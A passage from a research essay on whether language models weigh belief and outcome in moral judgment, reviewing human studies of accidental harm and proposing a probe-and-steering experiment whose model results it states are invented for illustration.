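Steering towards or away from one motive also changed the ratings of others. Pushing towards intent to harm raised the model's ratings of self-interest almost to the human level too, and further raised its ratings of concern for others, which were already too high. Pushing away from duty or concern lowered the ratings of both malicious motives. Wu and Shi describe this as movement by valence, but movement by valence alone should have lowered concern for others when the model was pushed towards malice. The steering vectors may partly make the model give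 higher numbers in general, since they come from the same position as the probes' readings. This can't be the whole effect, because in an earlier experiment a direction from concern for others to intent to harm changed the ratings of intent to harm and left the rating of concern almost unchanged.

### How far the result extends

The design can distinguish a missing representation from a suppressed one only when a linear probe can read the information. Wu and Shi point out that an internal reading near zero means there is no signal along one direction, and the model may store suspicions about Dr Bauer in another form. When they set the zero of the scale in two other ways, the surplus of virtue remained and the difference for intent to harm stayed small, between −0.08 and −0.20.

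The internal readings come from one model and one story. The run that tested the second registration used 200 new simulated respondents for each version of the story, and its results matched the pilot's to within 0.02. But the new respondents differed only in details such as age and gender, which barely affect the readings, so the close match is no evidence that the results hold for other stories. The story used here involves workplace fraud, which is plainly worth reporting. A story about a neighbour who reports a small unlicensed extension might reveal more of the malice that people suspect and models don't mention.

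Wu and Shi also could not tell whether tuning produced the pattern, because the base model's ratings fell in a narrow range. The base model's internal readings of intent to harm were no higher than the tuned model's, so they give no sign that tuning removed a tendency to attribute harmful intent.

Neither Raimondi and colleagues nor Wu and Shi tested whether the model's moral verdict depends on the intentions it attributes to a person. Wu and Dreher found that ratings of intent to harm predicted judgments of character less strongly in four of the five models than in people, but the models gave both ratings in the same reply, so either could have influenced the other. A researcher could test this directly by steering the model towards attributing intent to harm while it reads about Dr Bauer, and then asking only whether Dr Bauer is trustworthy.

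## A complete test: does a model excuse accidental harm?

Researchers have traced how language models keep track of a character's belief, but mostly without asking the models for a moral verdict. Grace's case lets researchers study the two together. If a model excuses her for the poisoned coffee because it represents her innocent belief, then changing that representation without changing the text should make the model condemn her. Experiments on people show how to vary the belief separately from the harm, and which verdicts to expect if the model judges as people do.

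### How people weigh belief and outcome

Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind*, and moral judgment, crossed two beliefs with two outcomes. For Grace, this gives four versions of the story:

- harmless coffee: she thinks the powder is sugar, and it is
- accident: she thinks it is sugar, but it is poison
- failed attempt: she thinks it is poison, but it is sugar
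- murder: she thinks it is poison, and it is

When people judged such stories in a brain scanner, their right temporo-parietal junction responded to all four versions, and most strongly to failed attempts, where they condemned someone who had done no harm. Young and Saxe (2009), in *Innocent intentions*, found that people with a stronger response there blamed accidents less. Young also describes an experiment in which disrupting the region with magnetic stimulation made participants more lenient towards failed attempts. This is causal evidence, but according to *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction*, only a handful of studies have tested whether the region affects moral judgment.

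Children understand false beliefs before they fully take them into account in moral judgment. Five-year-olds can predict that someone will look for an object where they last saw it, but they judge a person who causes harm because of a false belief as harshly as one who causes it on purpose. Children don't fully forgive accidents until about age seven. A model's success on false-belief tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether it will excuse Grace.

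Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, separated belief from desire as well as from outcome. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, either thinks the heat will burn it or doesn't, and either burns it or doesn't, which makes eight versions. Cushman wrote eight such stories and had 160 people answer each of four questions about them. The table gives the percentage of the variation in judgments that each factor explained:

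| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

Belief mattered most throughout, but the outcome mattered about seven times as much for blame and punishment as for wrongness. The effects of belief and outcome mostly added together. Belief mattered just as much when nobody got hurt, although a standard theory at the time, which treated causing harm as a precondition for blame, implied that it should matter much less. Other studies do find an interaction. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* reports a clear one between intention and outcome, though it was smaller than the effect of either factor alone. Human data therefore provide a more reliable benchmark for a model on the weight of belief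 than on the interaction.

Cushman proposed that people make moral judgments through two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for who caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the actor's mental state. Suppose Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned. Oddly, the theory predicts that people will blame Jenny less than if nobody had been burned, because the burn leads them to look for its cause and she didn't cause it. People did blame her less in this case.

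Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues (2013), in *Decoding moral judgments from neural representations of intentions*, used a method close to training a probe. They split each person's scans into two halves and checked whether the activity pattern for accidents in one half was more similar to the pattern for accidents in the other half than to the pattern for deliberate harm. Over three experiments with 53 people, the average similarity was 0.96 within a category and 0.81 between categories. Of the four regions they examined, only the right temporo-parietal junction showed a reliable difference. Among the 29 people with usable ratings, those with more distinct patterns distinguished more between accidents and deliberate harm in their judgments (correlation 0.6). In 16 autistic adults, the patterns for accidents and deliberate harm did not differ.

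It is hard to say what the pattern represents. If it represented guilty intentions, or merely reflected condemnation, it should have distinguished failed attempts from neutral acts, but it didn't. It also didn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Negative results from so few people are weak evidence, but they show why a probe that separates accidents from deliberate harm also needs to be tested on failed attempts and neutral acts.

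### Neighbouring evidence from models

Direct evidence on how language models judge accidents and failed attempts seems scarce. Results on related questions suggest that the wording of the question will affect the answers, as it does for people. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), models and people agreed almost completely on whether patients are responsible for their harmful behaviour, but the models were much less likely to say the patients were at fault. A researcher who asked only about fault might conclude that a model is forgiving when it just tends to avoid the word "fault".

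Models also seem to judge negligence much as ordinary people do. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models give more weight to what others usually do than to costs and benefits. A model may therefore blame Grace less if most people would have trusted the label.

Other findings are less encouraging. *SimpleToM* (2024) reports that models infer mental states better than they apply them, a gap that young children also show when judging accidents. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, models that agreed with people about a dilemma did not necessarily change their answers as people did when the details changed. Agreement with people about Grace's accident alone would therefore not show that a model weighs belief and outcome as people do.

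### Writing and scoring the four versions

All the model results from here on are invented.

The researcher writes 120 stories, each in four versions, and sets half of the stories aside. Grace's belief should depend on whether she or a visitor reads a notice saying that the container marked "sugar" holds poison. The notice is correct in two versions and mistaken in the other two. The visitor leaves before Grace arrives, because the model could blame someone who stayed, such as a tour guide, for not warning her. Conveying the belief with a verb would let the model respond to the verb alone. For example, in a pair of stories by Dungan and Young (2019), Paul turns off a friend's carbon monoxide detector. He "thought" it needed new batteries in one version and "knew" it was working in the other.

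The model then answers whether Grace did something wrong, and the score is

score = ln [*p*("yes") / *p*("no")]

The researcher averages it over several phrasings, including some where "yes" means that Grace did nothing wrong, with the sign reversed. Suppose the averages are:

| | Powder is sugar, coworker is fine | Powder is poison, coworker dies |
|---|---|---|
| Grace thinks it is sugar | −3.0 (harmless coffee) | −1.0 (accident) |
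| Grace thinks it is poison | 3.0 (failed attempt) | 4.0 (murder) |

Three numbers summarise the table:

belief weight = ½ × [(failed attempt − harmless coffee) + (murder − accident)] = ½ × (6.0 + 5.0) = 5.5

outcome weight = ½ × [(accident − harmless coffee) + (murder − failed attempt)] = ½ × (2.0 + 1.0) = 1.5

interaction = (murder − accident) − (failed attempt − harmless coffee) = 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.0

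The 5.0 difference between murder and accident measures how much Grace's innocent belief excuses the death. The researcher should repeat the calculation with a question about blame. If the belief weight for blame were 4.5 and the outcome weight 3.0, the model would reproduce the difference Cushman found between wrongness and blame.

The interaction depends on the scale. If the death added exactly 2.0 whatever Grace believed, murder would score 5.0 and the interaction would be zero. On the probability scale, the same death would raise the probability of "yes" from 5 to 27 per cent when Grace is innocent, but only from 95 to 99 per cent when she is guilty, which looks like a large interaction. The researcher therefore has to choose the scale before seeing the results.

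The interaction also measures whether the model responds to Grace's belief being false, because her belief is false in the accident and the failed attempt and true in the other two versions. A model that responded only to whether a belief is false, like the mismatch heads that Sahin and colleagues found, would therefore show an interaction but no belief weight. To excuse the accident and condemn the failed attempt, a model needs to represent what Grace believes as well as whether she is mistaken.

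Two controls use the same stories. In the first, the notice says that the container holds sweetener, so reading it changes Grace's belief, but her action is innocent either way. In the second, the notice about poison refers to a container across the room, and either Grace or the visitor reads it. This changes the wording but not the relevant belief. Neither change should affect the verdict much. Suppose the first moves the score by 0.2 and the second by 0.3.

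### A belief probe from stories about coloured water

A probe trained on Grace's stories might learn to detect guilt, so the training stories should involve no wrongdoing. In them, Omar stirs a powder into a glass of water. He does or doesn't expect the water to turn blue, depending on who read a notice, and whether it actually turns blue varies independently. The researcher trains the probe to predict from the hidden state whether Omar expects the color change, then tests the same probe on whether Grace expects to poison her coworker.

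Cushman and Young (2011) give a reason to expect this to work. They found evidence that people's moral judgments draw on representations of cause and intention that are not themselves moral. If the same is true of a model, it should represent cause and intention in the same way for Grace as for Omar. Suppose the probe is right for 94 per cent of new water stories and 84 per cent of Grace's stories. Suppose also that a probe trained the same way on an untrained copy of the model is right for 55 per cent of Grace's stories.

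People also infer a guiltier mind from a bad outcome, as *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) explains, so the probe should read the hidden state just after Grace spoons the powder into the cup. The outcome comes later in the text and can't affect that hidden state. A second reading at the end of the story can test whether a model makes the same inference as people. Suppose the average reading is 2.0 when Grace expects the harm, and in the accident it is −1.5 before the death and −1.2 after it. The death has then made her seem only slightly more aware of the danger.

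The sentence order needs to vary too, or the probe may learn which fact came first. In their stories, Young and Saxe (2008) put the belief before the clue about the danger half the time and after it the other half.

### Moving the belief into Grace's story

Next, the researcher runs the model on the accident and changes only the part of the hidden state that the probe reads:

*h*′ = *h* + (2.0 − *v*·*h*) × *v*

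Here *v* is the probe's direction, rescaled to length 1, and 2.0 is the average reading in stories where the person expects the effect. When *v*·*h* is −1.5, the researcher adds 3.5*v* to *h*, which raises the reading to 2.0. The researcher makes this change at every word piece from the notice onwards, because the model could otherwise recover the original belief from the text.

Suppose the score for the accident rises from −1.0 to 1.5. The model now probably answers "yes", and the change has removed 2.5 of the 5.0 points (50 per cent) by which the model excused Grace. Copying the hidden state from the failed attempt would be less informative, because the copy might include the model's verdict on that story. A direction from the water stories should contain no condemnation, since nobody in them did anything wrong.

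The opposite change, setting the reading in the failed attempt to −1.5, resembles the magnetic stimulation experiment and should make the model more lenient. If the score falls from 3.0 to 0.6, the change has removed 40 per cent of the 6.0-point gap between the failed attempt and harmless coffee.

The researcher also needs a rival direction, as in Xu and Sun's competing-target test. A direction for what the powder really is, built from the same water stories, should have little effect on the verdict. Suppose it moves the verdict on the accident by 0.4. The model should also still answer correctly that the container holds poison. The researcher can test whether the mechanism is specific to morality by writing similar stories about manners, such as one where a guest takes the host's chair by mistake, and comparing the effects as shares of each total, as Liga and colleagues did.

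### Thresholds and new stories

Before using the 60 stories set aside, the researcher writes down what will count as success. The thresholds are partly arbitrary, but choosing them first prevents the researcher from adjusting them to fit the results.

| Measure | Threshold | First 60 stories | New 60 stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excuse (murder − accident) | At least 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Larger effect of the two wording and belief controls | At most 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
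| Probe's advantage over the untrained copy, in percentage points | At least 15 | 29 | 24 |
| Share of the excuse removed by changing the belief | At least 25% | 50% | 41% |
| Share removed by the rival direction | At most 10% | 8% | 9% |

The confidence intervals should also lie entirely beyond the thresholds, and they should account for differences between stories, which is why Cushman treated each story as one case. A thousand slightly different prompts about Grace would provide little evidence of how a model judges Paul.

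The new stories also need to be absent from the model's training data. Grace's coffee and Jenny's welding were published years ago, and a model may have been trained on both the stories and the findings. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which models generally did better than non-experts on published vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details.

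### Separating the three theories

So far the test concerns only mindreading. Appraisal theory adds that Grace's belief matters because it changes who seems responsible for the death. To test this, the researcher finds a direction for Grace's responsibility, holds its reading at the level it had in the accident, and changes the belief again. If the score now rises only from −1.0 to −0.4, most of the earlier 2.5-point rise would depend on the appraisal. The reading should also be high when Grace deliberately gives her coworker a pleasant surprise, since otherwise the direction may simply represent condemnation.

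Dual-process theory predicts a conflict in judging the accident, and Cushman reports that the 2007 brain scans showed signs of conflict only for accidents. The researcher could look for attention heads in the model whose removal raises the accident's score by, say, 1.2 but changes the scores for the other three versions by no more than 0.2. The same heads should also help the model ignore a misleading cue in a non-moral task.

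Two further variations need no access to the model's internals. In one, the failed attempt ends with the coworker dying of an unrelated cause, which should reduce blame if Cushman's two processes are at work. In the other, the coworker's death is either painless or agonising. Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) found in *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame* that people judged more severely when brain areas involved in empathy for pain were more active. If the outcome affects a model's verdict through a similar process, a painful death should raise the score for the accident more than a painless one.

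Researchers have carried out some of these steps separately. Prakash et al. and Sahin et al. changed belief information inside models, Wu and Shi trained probes for motives on everyday events, and Tak et al. isolated an appraisal of responsibility. None of them varied belief and outcome independently, measured how changing a belief inside a model affected its moral verdict, or checked whether an appraisal mediated that effect.

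The invented results fit the first and third rows of the table below, which is possible because the theories don't exclude one another.

| Result | Mindreading | Appraisal | Dual-process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the belief removes much of the excuse, but not when responsibility is held fixed | Supported | Supported | Not tested |
| Changing the belief removes much of the excuse even when responsibility is held fixed | Supported | Responsibility is not the main route | Not tested |
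| Some heads matter only for accidents and for non-moral conflicts | Compatible, with belief as one side of the conflict | Not tested | Supported |
| The model excuses Grace and the probe works, but changing the belief does nothing | Fits the verdicts only; the belief that matters may be stored elsewhere | Undecided | Undecided |
| The model reports Grace's belief correctly but hardly excuses her | Counts against it, as with young children | Counts against it if the model represents her as not responsible | Fits a response to harm that nothing overrides, but also a simple focus on outcomes |
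| The verdict depends on whether the belief is false, whatever its content | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| The notice about the other container changes the verdict as much as the notice about Grace's | Does not fit; the model may be reacting to "Grace" near "poison" | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| The model excuses Grace in the first 60 stories but not in the new ones | No conclusion; it may have learned familiar plots | No conclusion | No conclusion |
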